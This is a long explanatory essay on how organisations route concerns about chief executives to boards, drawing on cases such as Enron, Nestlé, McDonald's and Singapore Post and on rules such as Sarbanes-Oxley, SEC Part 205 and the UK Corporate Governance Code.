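# How organisations assign responsibility for escalating concerns about senior leaders

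## How a concern about a chief executive reaches someone who can act

Escalation means passing a concern upward to someone with the authority to deal with it. In most workplaces, an employee who suspects a colleague tells a manager who outranks that colleague. A senior leader (a chief executive, president or other head of an organisation) has no manager and answers only to a board or its equivalent. Board members are mostly part-time, and they learn much of what they know about the organisation from the leader they are supposed to supervise. If the organisation has not decided in advance how a concern about that leader should reach the board, the person who is worried has to work out what to do.

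Frauds by senior people tend to go undetected for longer. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), frauds by owners or executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. The median loss was $475,000 for owners or executives and $50,000 for employees. Executives' access to larger sums probably explains much of the difference in losses, but the difference in duration is harder to explain that way. However, examiners chose which cases to submit, and fraud is only one of the concerns people have about leaders.

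### Who stands above a chief executive

In a company, the board of directors can act on a concern about the chief executive. Leblanc (2023), in *Consulting Advice on Investigations into Possible CEO Misconduct*, calls hiring and firing the chief executive a board's most important job. But chief executives often sit on the board, sometimes with their deputies, so a concern needs to reach the independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to management.

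Many companies listed in London must follow the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) or explain why they depart from it. Under the Code, the same person should not be both chair and chief executive, and a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. At least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent. The board must explain itself to shareholders if it counts as independent anyone who worked for the company within the last five years or has close family ties to its senior staff. One independent director serves as "senior independent director", acting as a go-between for the other directors and leading the yearly appraisal of the chair. A concern about the chief executive can therefore go to the chair, and a concern about the chair can go to the senior independent director. In the United States, one person is often both chair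 and chief executive, and the independent directors then usually choose their own lead director.

Committees, especially the audit committee, do much of the work. The audit committee is made up of independent directors and oversees accounts, auditors and, in many companies, complaints.

A charity's trustees do the job of a company's directors. They are often volunteers, and there are no shareholders above them, so there is little above them except a regulator or a court. Arrangements vary more in public bodies. A minister, a parliament or a group of member states may appoint the head, in which case the board that hears a concern may lack the power to dismiss them. In Scotland's health service, *Investigating concerns about senior leaders* (2024), from the Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO), asks health bodies who would investigate a concern about the chief executive, the chair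 or both.

### The path of a concern

First, someone has to notice a problem, but few people work closely with a chief executive, and each sees only part of what he does. A chief executive who decides who attends each meeting also decides, perhaps unintentionally, who can compare what he told different groups.

The witness then has to decide whether to speak up. The chief executive controls pay, promotion and dismissal, so retaliation (harm done to someone because they raised a concern) is an obvious fear. Experimenters have measured another obstacle, the belief that somebody else will speak up.

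The person with the concern then decides whom to tell. ACFE found that, among whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a hotline or other formal mechanism, 32% went first to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. For the people who work closest to a chief executive, that supervisor is the chief executive. *Whistleblowing as a governance issue*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, reports that many whistleblowers bypass the hotline and speak to senior leaders they know, including non-executive directors. Australian law treats every director as an "eligible recipient", so an informal conversation with one of them can give the whistleblower legal protection. However, this also means that information about a chief executive can be scattered among all the directors.

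The recipient then has to judge the nature and seriousness of the concern. PwC's *Overseeing internal investigations* (2025) recommends a written protocol under which anything involving the integrity of management goes immediately to the chair of the audit committee. Without one, the first person to read a hotline report may well be a general counsel or compliance chief who owes their job to the executive it concerns. Saquella's opinion piece *Chief Executive Officers, accountability and hidden violations* (2025) argues that chief executives often have considerable influence over what reaches their boards. Jessica Magee, a lawyer quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Oversight of special investigations* (2023), urged audit committee members to ask management who receives, escalates and addresses complaints. That is sound advice for most complaints, but when a complaint is about management, directors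 need to get the answer from someone outside management.

If top management is under suspicion, PwC advises that the audit committee or a special committee should lead the investigation. It adds that the company's regular law firm may be too close to management to be objective, and that nobody should discuss the scope or findings with possible witnesses. *C-suite Investigations* (2025), by Rubin Thomlinson, a Canadian firm that conducts such inquiries, points out that even an outside investigator needs someone inside the organisation to supply policies and witnesses' email addresses, and that this person must have no conflict of interest and not be a witness. Boards can keep the leaders under investigation out of the process. One chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that when whistleblowers complained about her and the chair,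 the board immediately told both that they would have no part in the investigation. A special committee hired a law firm, which took tens of thousands of documents straight from the IT staff.

According to BusinessLIVE (2023), the board of the oil company BP investigated allegations about its chief executive, Bernard Looney, in May 2022. BP (2023) says that in July 2022 he gave the board assurances about his past relationships with colleagues and his future behaviour. He resigned in September 2023, telling the company that he had not been fully transparent. That December the board concluded that he had "knowingly misled" it and dismissed him. The directors had depended on Looney for the facts, and his assurances had stood for fourteen months.

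Lawyers at King & Spalding describe "ownership" of an investigation as accountability for both its process and its outcome. They list the chief executive, the general counsel, the board and its audit committee as possible owners. When the investigation is about the chief executive, the chief executive cannot own it, and the general counsel is a doubtful choice. Whoever does own it must decide what to do about the findings and needs the power to dismiss the chief executive, since otherwise even a good report from an honest investigator may not lead to action.

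Last, the person who spoke up should hear back. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which protects whistleblowers, requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Someone who hears nothing cannot tell whether an inquiry is slow or has stopped, so it is hard to judge when to try up-the-ladder reporting, which is taking a concern to successively higher levels until someone responds adequately. Above the board, the next level is usually outside the organisation.

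Nestlé's dismissal of its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, in September 2025 followed nearly all of this path. In May an anonymous tip to the company's "Speak Up" hotline alleged that he was in a relationship with a subordinate. CFO Dive reports that an internal investigation, overseen by the board, found no evidence, and that Freixe denied the relationship in a personal statement. More reports then came in. Food Processing's *Multiple Complaints and Multiple Investigations Led to Nestle CEO Firing* quotes the finance chief, Anna Manz, as saying that they carried "slightly different information". The board then opened a second, external inquiry, which led to the dismissal. Patrick and Wallace (2025) report in *Nestlé CEO's unraveling started with a tip to an employee hotline* that Freixe did not respond to requests for comment.

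The first tip reached the board but still failed. Semafor's *Nestlé’s CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe* notes that the chair, Paul Bulcke, was a former Nestlé chief executive and played a large part in choosing Freixe. Nestlé told Swissinfo that the board "acted immediately" and that the investigation was rigorous. In either case, further reports reopened the question when they reached someone who could compare them with the first.

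### Complaints about rules and doubts about character

The Nestlé reports went through an internal reporting channel, meaning a hotline, web form or named office where staff can raise concerns. A complaint made that way has a date and a file, and somebody has to close it. An informal warning is a concern passed on outside any complaint procedure, in conversation, a message or a private memo. It may be better informed than the complaint and may come from someone far more senior, but nobody has to log or answer it.

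Concerns also differ in how easily they fit a category of misconduct. Skadden's *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021), a law firm's guide for directors, has the board begin by asking whether the conduct, if true, would be a crime, a regulatory violation, a breach of company policy, a breach of the executive's contract, or a reputational concern. The alleged relationship at Nestlé is easy to classify because the company's code of conduct covered it. A concern is harder to classify when, for example, a finance director comes to think that the chief executive tells each colleague whatever will get that colleague to agree. Each instance has an innocent explanation and breaks no rule, and the finance director might struggle to say when the pattern started. The finance director would have almost nothing to write on a complaint form with boxes for the date, the policy breached and the names of witnesses.

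Legal protection also tends to depend on an alleged breach. The EU Directive protects people who report "breaches of Union law", and a doubt about someone's candour is not in itself a breach. Rubin Thomlinson similarly recommend an investigation for an alleged breach of policy, since it yields findings of fact. For complaints about management or widespread discontent, they recommend a "workplace assessment", which samples employees' views. An assessment is better suited to doubts about a leader's judgement, but it measures how common a view is, and the finance director may be one of only three people in a position to hold it.

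Yet these doubts bear directly on the board's main job. Directors who have lost confidence in a chief executive can replace him without proving a breach. A board that hears only about broken rules misses much of the evidence for that decision.

A channel for vague unease could fill up with grudges and harm an unpopular but honest leader. English schools have had to deal with this risk. Under the statutory guidance *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), staff should pass on any "low-level" concern about how an adult has behaved, even if it is no more than a "nagging doubt". The concern goes to a named person, who records it in writing, and the school reviews the records for patterns. To protect the adult concerned, the records are confidential and low-level concerns are generally left out of references. *Responding to low-level concerns about staff or volunteers* (2026), from the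 British children's charity NSPCC, extends the idea to every organisation that works with children. The system would need changes to work in a boardroom, because even a nagging doubt in a school has to concern conduct at odds with a written staff code, and few codes say much about candour with colleagues. Its useful feature is that concerns go to one person, who can consider a doubt that would not justify action by itself alongside any others already reported.

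### An illustration: five people, one incident each

A hypothetical example can show how much difference pooling makes. Five people each know of one incident involving a chief executive, and there are five people they might tell. Three incidents together would justify an inquiry.

Say all five speak up, each choosing a recipient at random. Any given recipient then hears each report with probability 1/5, and the chance of hearing at least three is

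10 × (1/5)³ × (4/5)² + 5 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5) + (1/5)⁵ = 0.058.

Suppose five employees each report a concern about the chief executive, and each picks one of five possible recipients at random. The chance that a given recipient hears at least three of the reports is about 5.8%. Two recipients cannot both hear three of the five, so the chance that one of them does is five times this, or about 29%. With a single named recipient it is 100%, because that person receives every report.

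Now let each witness speak up only with probability 0.6. A given recipient hears each report with probability 0.12, and the same sum, multiplied by five, comes to about 7%. For the single recipient it is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

| | Five possible recipients | One named recipient |
|---|---|---|
| All five people report | 29% | 100% |
| Each reports with probability 0.6 | 7% | 68% |

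The example assumes that the witnesses decide independently, that the recipients never share what they hear, and that anyone who hears of three incidents recognises the pattern. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, because five recipients who kept a shared log would do exactly as well as one. People also do not choose recipients at random, and if most of them favour the same trusted director, the figure for scattered reports rises.

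Naming one person might also put some witnesses off. But even if each witness's chance of speaking fell from certainty to 0.4, the single recipient in the example would still hear enough about 32% of the time, slightly better than the 29% for five scattered recipients when every witness speaks. A bad recipient is a more serious problem. If the only recipient would suppress whatever he heard, the chance of the concern getting through would fall from 100% to zero, compared with a fall from 29% to 23% if one of the five would do so.

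### Three questions for any arrangement

An organisation should name in advance a designated recipient, a person or body responsible for receiving concerns about the chief executive and acting on them. That responsibility has to cover informal warnings and doubts as well as completed forms, or the best-placed witnesses will take their concerns elsewhere.

Organisations need a conflict rule to determine who receives a report when the usual recipient is its subject or answers to its subject. Such rules may not cover every type of concern. In English schools, an allegation of harm against a headteacher goes to the chair of governors or, in an independent school, to the proprietor. However, the provisions on low-level concerns make the headteacher the ultimate decision-maker on all of them, with no stated exception for those about the headteacher.

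A person who hears a concern may have no duty to act on it. A hotline operator, for example, receives reports but does not decide what to do about them. A director may listen to a colleague's worry and assume that the chair already knows. The EU Directive lets one department receive reports and another follow them up, but the organisation must designate the one that follows up.

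## Company rules that send complaints to independent directors, 1991 to 2026

American rules on reporting wrongdoing inside companies began with the Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, which took effect on 1 November 1991 and gave federal judges a method for fining companies convicted of crimes. A company that had made a serious effort to prevent the crime would receive a smaller fine. The rules first directed certain complaints to independent directors in 2002, after Enron collapsed.

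The idea of giving lighter sentences to companies that already had compliance programmes came late. *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Jackson and Grilli) describes a public hearing in June 1986 at which witnesses discussed such programmes only as something a judge might impose on a convicted company. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a thirty-year review for the US Sentencing Commission, traces the idea of a lighter sentence to hearings held after July 1988.

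The Commission's 1991 criteria for an effective programme included a publicised system for employees to report crimes without fear of retribution. In 2004 the Commission moved the criteria from its commentary into a separate guideline, specified the board's oversight duties and extended compulsory ethics training to top management.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge starts from a base fine, normally the largest of the company's gain, the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused, and a figure from a table. The judge then multiplies the base fine by a range that depends on the company's "culpability score". The score starts at 5 points, which gives a range of 1 to 2 times the base fine. An effective compliance programme takes off 3 points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times. For a base fine of $10 million, this reduces the range from $10–20 million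 to $4–8 million.

The guideline leaves each company to decide who reads the reports, and it covers only criminal conduct. Grilli and colleagues count 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, of which only 11 received the discount. Almost 90% had no compliance programme, which the researchers take as a sign that lacking one may contribute to prosecution. That may be so, but about 70% of these organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have such programmes whether or not they break the law. Prosecutors may also decline to charge a company because its programme is good, and then it never appears in the figures. A fair test would compare these organisations with similar ones that were not prosecuted.

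### Caremark and the board's duty to have a reporting system

In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, a Delaware judge, gave directors a more personal reason to care about reporting systems. Caremark International, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The two sides settled, and Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair.

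Allen approved the settlement and thought the shareholders' claims weak, but he wrote in his opinion that directors owe the company a duty to try in good faith to ensure that it has an information and reporting system the board considers adequate. He cited the Sentencing Guidelines as one reason a sensible board could not ignore the subject.

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the opinion affected far more than one healthcare firm. But it made directors liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a system. Allen thought this might be the hardest claim in company law for a shareholder to win. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the standard and confirmed that directors can also be liable if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it.

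In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a claim go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests for years. No board committee dealt with food safety, and no procedure required managers to tell the directors about the tests.

Directors have wide discretion over how such a system works. Caremark does not prevent a board from choosing one in which every report passes through the chief executive. That arrangement is adequate unless a report concerns the chief executive or something he approved.

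### Sherron Watkins's warning at Enron

Enron, the Houston energy company, had a code of ethics and an audit committee chaired by a retired accounting professor. In August 2001 its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned after six months in the job, and the chair, Kenneth Lay, took it back. The next day Sherron Watkins, a vice president who worked for the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, sent Lay an anonymous letter. "I am incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals," she wrote. A week later she met Lay and gave him a longer memo. She was worried about deals that kept losses out of Enron's accounts, many of them with partnerships that Fastow ran.

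Watkins's warning was informal but detailed, and Lay ordered an inquiry. But he had chaired the board when it set aside Enron's conflict-of-interest rules so that Fastow could run the partnerships. If the inquiry had proved Watkins right, it would have reflected badly on Lay too. Enron gave the work to Vinson & Elkins, its regular law firm, although Watkins had advised against using the firm because it had worked on some of the deals.

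Under the review's narrow terms, the lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or examine each transaction in detail. They interviewed a small group of Enron executives and two Andersen partners. On 15 October they reported that the facts did not call for a wider independent investigation, although they warned that some of the deals looked bad. The next day Enron announced a quarterly loss of more than $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

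In February 2002 a special committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, concluded that the scope and method of Vinson & Elkins's inquiry had largely determined its result. The law firm defended its work before Congress.

Two days after Watkins met Lay, a lawyer at the same firm advised Enron on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept her on and moved her to another post.

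No rule had directed Watkins to the audit committee. If she had gone there, the directors could have hired lawyers who had no part in the deals, but no rule required them to do so or required Enron to have a procedure for handling her complaint.

### Section 301: complaints go to the audit committee

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 301 put audit committees in charge of complaints about accounts. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, implemented that section through Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing companies that do not comply.

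eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the current text of the rule in the online federal code, requires each audit committee to set up two sets of procedures. One is for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The other lets employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. When it adopted the rule, the SEC explained that complaints from any source count, but that only employees are entitled to the anonymous route. It turned down a suggestion to limit the requirement to staff who work on financial reporting.

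The rule also bars committee members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company or being affiliated with it. The committee can hire its own lawyers, and the company must pay them whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The SEC reasoned that a committee and its advisers might be less willing to challenge management if management controlled their pay. At Enron, by contrast, management had chosen the lawyers and set the limits of their work.

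The rule covers only companies with securities listed on an exchange. It excludes companies whose shares trade only over the counter and private companies, including AI developers that have not sold shares to the public. A newly listed company may start with one independent member on its audit committee, but it needs a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. Some foreign companies may use a separate board of auditors instead of an audit committee.

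The rule would clearly have covered Watkins's memo. It would not cover a complaint that a chief executive harasses staff, or misleads directors about something other than the accounts, although a company can accept such complaints through the same hotline.

The SEC also considered prescribing how the procedures should work. The supporters were mainly consultants and firms selling hotline services, along with some investors' representatives. The SEC decided that a small company and a multinational would need different systems, so it left the choice to each committee. A committee may therefore allow the general counsel to open and sort complaints. The rule has no provision for conflicts of interest when a complaint is about the general counsel or the chief executive. Unlike British bank rules, it does not make a single director answerable.

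Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) notes that neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the rules specify what an audit committee must do with a complaint. The committee needs procedures for the "treatment" of complaints, but a weak procedure satisfies that wording. The Act is stricter about retaliation. Section 806 prohibits publicly traded companies from retaliating against whistleblowers in securities fraud cases and lets employees who suffer retaliation sue, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2010).

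### Part 205: how a lawyer climbs the ladder

Section 301 gave employees a route to the audit committee but did not require anyone to use it. Part 205 of the SEC's regulations, in force since 2003, does require lawyers who advise companies on securities matters to report up the ladder within the company. When the SEC proposed the rules, it explained that section 307 of the Act required it to impose this duty.

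The lawyers' duty begins with credible evidence of a "material violation", meaning evidence from which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. The text published by the SEC (2012) covers breaches of securities law and breaches of fiduciary duty, including "abuse of trust". A chief executive who deceives the board may well be committing a violation, so the lawyers' rule covers conduct that the rule for audit committees does not.

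| Who receives the lawyer's report | When |
|---|---|
| The chief legal officer, or the chief legal officer and chief executive together | At once |
| The audit committee | If neither officer gives an appropriate response within a reasonable time |
| Another committee made up only of independent directors | The same, if there is no audit committee |
| The full board | The same, if there is no independent committee either |

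The chief legal officer must look into the report. If she finds no violation, she must tell the lawyer and explain why. Otherwise, she must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. If the directors still don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must explain to them and the officers he first told why he is dissatisfied. He may then reveal confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent if he reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent or repair substantial injury to the company or its investors.

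If the lawyer reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, Part 205 allows him to go straight to the audit committee. This is the closest the rules come to addressing conflicts of interest, but the lawyer never has to use this route, and an accusation against the chief executive does not trigger it automatically. The lawyer can avoid telling an accused chief executive by reporting only to the chief legal officer, but the chief legal officer will often work for the chief executive.

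A company can also set up a "qualified legal compliance committee" in advance. It needs at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who are not company employees. Lawyers who report to this committee have met their duty and do not have to judge the company's response. The committee is responsible for follow-up. It decides whether to investigate, recommends remedies by majority vote, and can notify the SEC if the company fails to carry them out. However, it must inform the chief legal officer and the chief executive of every report unless the futility provision applies.

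A report can also stop early in other ways. A junior lawyer complies by telling a supervising lawyer, who then takes over the duty. A company's response can count as appropriate if, with the directors' consent, it has a lawyer review the evidence and that lawyer advises that it has a "colorable defense", meaning one plausible enough to argue. Only the SEC can enforce Part 205, so neither shareholders nor lawyers whose reports are ignored can sue under it.

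### The 2010 amendment and the head of compliance

Until 2010, a company lost its discount for a compliance programme under the Sentencing Guidelines if a member of its top management had taken part in the crime. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that an amendment that year allowed the discount in such cases, on several conditions. Whoever runs the compliance programme must report directly to the board or one of its committees. The programme must have detected the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have promptly told the authorities. Nobody running the programme may have taken part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately avoided learning about it.

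A company with 5,000 employees, a base fine of $10 million and a chief executive who took part in the crime would have a culpability score of 10, including 5 points for his involvement, and face a fine of $20–40 million. The compliance discount would lower the score to 7 and the fine to $14–28 million. If the company also reported the crime before there was a threat of government investigation, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility, the score would drop by another 5 points and the fine would fall to $4–8 million.

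The U.S. Sentencing Commission defines a direct reporting line as express authority to communicate personally with the board or its committee. The compliance head must be able to do this promptly on any matter involving possible crime, and at least once a year on how the compliance programme is working. The definition does not cover who appoints the compliance head or sets her pay, so she may have the right to call the audit committee's chair about the chief executive but still depend on the chief executive for her bonus.

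A company can forgo the discount, and the sentencing record suggests that very few will ever claim it. Grilli and colleagues think the Guidelines' main achievement is that their criteria are widely accepted outside the courts. On that view, a board's best reason to adopt the reporting line may be that it is widely seen as good practice.

### McDonald's and the duty of officers to report upward

In January 2023 a Delaware court went further and held that executives also have a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, global head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he and the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had encouraged a party atmosphere at headquarters, that Fairhurst's department had ignored complaints of sexual harassment, and that Fairhurst had harassed employees himself. Restaurant workers had filed coordinated harassment complaints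 with the federal employment discrimination agency in 2016 and 2018, and walked out in several cities.

Fairhurst asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Delaware law recognised no oversight duty for officers. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed, reasoning that directors depend on officers for information and that officers are in a much better position to spot problems early. An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems within his own area and must not consciously ignore red flags there. He has to address them or report them upward. Laster added that an especially serious red flag might require an officer to speak up even if it fell outside his own area.

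The ruling assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and no trial tested them. The case ended on 1 March 2023. Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because the facts alleged showed that they had responded to the problem once they knew of it. He then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because it belonged to the company and the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to pursue it. McDonald's had already fired Fairhurst and Easterbrook in November 2019, Easterbrook over a relationship with an employee, which he called a mistake.

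For most executives, reporting upward means reporting to the chief executive. If the red flag is the chief executive's own conduct, the only sensible place to report it is the board. An officer who stays silent in bad faith then risks personal liability, which gives him a reason to speak up despite the fear of losing his job. But the ruling concerns officers of Delaware companies and does not help a junior engineer. The outcome of the case also shows how hard it is for shareholders to enforce the duty when the board prefers not to act.

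### What the evidence on hotlines can show

By the 2010s most large listed companies had a hotline. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), the accounting scholar Eugene Soltes tested whether these hotlines worked by contacting nearly 250 companies through them with enquiries about alleged misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies he met an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone number, a web link that led nowhere useful or an email that bounced. This is direct evidence because he used the hotlines as an employee would. However, it covers only the first step of making contact, and a working hotline may still send a complaint about the chief executive to the chief executive's own staff.

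Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, also accounting scholars, analysed more than a million records of internal reports made at American public companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). A one-standard-deviation increase in staff use of the reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement amounts over the following three years.

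Hotlines may prevent lawsuits, since a manager who hears about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But a company whose staff trust management may get more reports and fewer lawsuits because of that trust, and the hotline itself may add little. The finding can't separate these explanations because companies were not randomly assigned busy or quiet hotlines. It is still evidence against a common fear among executives that many reports are a sign of a company in trouble.

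The records came from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems and has an interest in showing that they pay for themselves. In NAVEX's yearly benchmark for 2024, the median was 1.57 reports per 100 employees. That figure covers NAVEX's customers, who chose to buy a hotline, and includes reports of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with executives.

Figures on fraud have a different weakness. In the 2024 edition of the ACFE's study, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds examined, far more than any other method. *Will You Listen?* (Mak and See Tho, 2025) cites the study's breakdown of these tips: 52% came from employees, 21% from customers, 11% from suppliers and 15% from anonymous sources. The tips from customers and suppliers are a good reason to open a hotline to people outside the company. However, the ACFE's sample includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so the figures cannot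 show what proportion of all frauds tips would catch. Tips can also reach a manager or an auditor without a hotline.

All these figures combine reports about senior leaders with reports about everyone else. A channel that works well for reports of warehouse theft could fail for complaints about senior leaders. Executives' frauds last longer, which is consistent with such a failure, but executives could also be better at hiding fraud.

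### A count of 536 companies in Singapore

Since January 2022 the Singapore Exchange has required every company with a primary listing to have a whistleblowing policy. The company must explain in its annual report how it has designated an independent function to investigate whistleblowing reports, and its audit committee must oversee the arrangements. The rule leaves much to companies' discretion. Mak and See Tho's study, mainly a survey of the published policies of 536 companies, shows how companies interpret it.

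All 536 companies said they had a policy, but 127 did not disclose an independent function to investigate complaints. Of the remaining 409, another 149 named no function that the researchers considered likely to be independent, such as the audit committee, internal audit or an outside firm. The other 260 companies, fewer than half of the total, appeared to meet the requirement.

More encouragingly, the most common recipient was the chair of the audit committee, named by 277 companies, followed by the committee as a whole (145) and supervisors (79). Many companies listed more than one recipient, and 60 did not disclose any. Mak and See Tho recommend offering several options, at least one of them at board level, provided that every complaint reaches the board or an independent committee, whoever receives it first. This keeps reports from being scattered while still giving nervous employees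 some choice.

Of the 379 companies that disclosed how many complaints they had received, 355 (94%) reported none. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 300 employees should expect between four and five reports a year, and its chance of receiving none would be under 1% if reports arrive independently. Even if that rate is four times too high for Singapore, the chance would be only about 31%. Some of the companies that reported none may count only formal whistleblowing cases and leave out ordinary grievances. Even so, Mak and See Tho are right that boards should ask whether staff are afraid or the policy is not working. Singtel, the telecoms group, disclosed 103 reports and how many of them it had substantiated, which is probably better evidence that its hotline works than a report of zero would be.

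One company offered $50,000 for evidence that led to an executive director or senior manager being convicted or admitting guilt, but no more than $2,000 for evidence against anyone else. The researchers would prefer rewards that did not depend on rank. But the higher sum has some justification, since reporting an executive is riskier and executives' frauds tend to cost more.

In 2024 a whistleblower alleged that staff in Singapore Post's international business had entered false delivery codes to avoid contractual penalties. Internal audit investigated, overseen by the audit committee, and the company dismissed three managers. Further work with outside lawyers then examined how senior executives had handled the reports. In December 2024 the company dismissed its chief executive, its finance chief and the head of the international business, saying they had been "grossly negligent" in handling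 the internal investigations and the renewal of the customer's contract. All three said they were challenging their dismissal. A conflict rule that applies only to people named in the original report would not cover a case like this, in which the chief executive became a subject because of how he handled a complaint about staff well below him.

### Nestlé in 2025

Nestlé's hotline received the first report about Laurent Freixe in May 2025, after he had become chief executive in September 2024, but the first inquiry found nothing. None of the American rules described here governed the board's response, because the report was not about accounting and Nestlé's shares trade in the United States only over the counter.

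When the board opened a second inquiry, it could check Freixe's denial against the later reports. Nestlé said on 1 September that its chair, Paul Bulcke, and lead independent director, Pablo Isla, had overseen the investigation with support from outside counsel. The investigation found that Freixe had an undisclosed relationship with a direct subordinate, in breach of the code of conduct. Nestlé dismissed him the same day, without a severance package. Two weeks later it announced that Isla would replace Bulcke as chair on 1 October, months earlier than planned.

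Accounts differ on how quickly the board acted. Hodge, a business journalist, writes in *Compliance Week* that the dismissal came within days of the board finding out through a whistleblower. That fits only if the days are counted from when the second inquiry confirmed the relationship, which was more than three months after the first report. Nestlé has defended its response as immediate and rigorous. In *From Hotline to Headline*, an article for company directors, Cherepanova (2026) writes that a perception that the board fell short of expectations added to shareholders' doubts. She recommends that boards agree in advance on a protocol for investigating a chief executive and rehearse it.

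A sound first inquiry can still find no evidence, because an anonymous tip may contain little to investigate. The board's decision to rely on an internal inquiry at the start is probably easier to criticise. The investigators were looking into the man who ran their company, and they were overseen by a board whose chair, Bulcke, had helped to choose him. Isla was the obvious person to take charge from the first report, with outside lawyers who answered only to him.

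Hodge also suspects that companies are keener to act on complaints when they can blame one person and contain the damage. Freixe's case fits that description, because Nestlé had a written rule, a breach it could establish and a single person to dismiss. Even so, it needed a second set of reports.

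## Recipients outside the executive line in banks, hospitals and UN agencies, 2003 to 2026

British listed companies have had senior independent directors, the counterpart to Nestlé's lead independent director, since 2003. Derek Higgs proposed the post that January in his review of the governance code, after the failures of the telecoms company Marconi and the insurer Equitable Life. Sanderson, Meynell and Grossman write in *The Role of the Senior Independent Director (UK)* (2021) that Higgs wanted major shareholders to have someone to approach if the chair or chief executive had failed to resolve a concern. Critics feared that the post would weaken the chair.

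Banks and hospitals later created posts for hearing concerns, and UN agencies gave the work to internal investigators. These recipients differ in how much they depend on the chief executive and in what they can do about a concern.

### The senior independent director

Under the Financial Reporting Council's Code, the senior independent director should act as a sounding board for the chair and an intermediary for shareholders and the other directors. The senior independent director should also lead the non-executive directors when they meet without the chair, both for the chair's yearly appraisal and whenever else they need to. So if directors come to doubt both the chair and the chief executive, the senior independent director already has the standing to call them together.

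A finance director who sits on the board, or a large shareholder, can therefore take a concern about the chief executive to the senior independent director, even if the chair and chief executive are close. The Code does not provide this route for a head of engineering who is not a director. Under its separate provisions for the workforce, staff should be able to raise concerns in confidence or anonymously, and those concerns should be independently investigated. A company may also appoint a non-executive director to engage with staff, who need not be the senior independent director.

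Sanderson and colleagues found that 26% of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, gave the job of senior independent director to the chair of the audit committee, and 7% gave it to the director responsible for engaging with staff. Either combination makes it more likely that one director will receive both a hotline complaint and another director's private doubts about the same person.

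The Council's 2018 guidance suggested that the senior independent director might step in when, for example, the chair and chief executive were in dispute or unusually close, or decisions were being made without the full board's approval. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) has since incorporated the older document. It is not mandatory, but it tells boards to treat a dominant chief executive and a fear of speaking up as signs of a possible culture problem.

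One former chief executive told Sanderson and colleagues about a chair he found very difficult to work with. He had wondered whom he could go to, and thought he would need a strong reason to complain. The senior independent director noticed the problem, approached him and dealt with it. The post worked as intended, but only because the director was paying attention. Another person they quoted thought most senior independent directors would say they only do the annual review of the chair. These are anonymous remarks gathered by Russell Reynolds, a firm that recruits directors, so they show how the job can vary but not how often it works.

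The senior independent director also has little power alone. Removing a chief executive requires the board, and Sanderson and colleagues warn that a chair's terms of appointment often do not clearly define how the chair can be removed. The director may also be the obvious internal candidate for chair, and so have a personal interest in any complaint about the current one. Some companies therefore bar their senior independent director from succeeding the chair.

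### The whistleblowers' champion

A parliamentary commission on banking standards made recommendations on whistleblowing in 2013, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, responded with new rules. The FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing* requires insurers and all but the smallest British banks to have a whistleblowers' champion. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director, but a firm without one need not appoint one just for this role. A bank must assign the role to a named senior manager under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior people in finance personally accountable.

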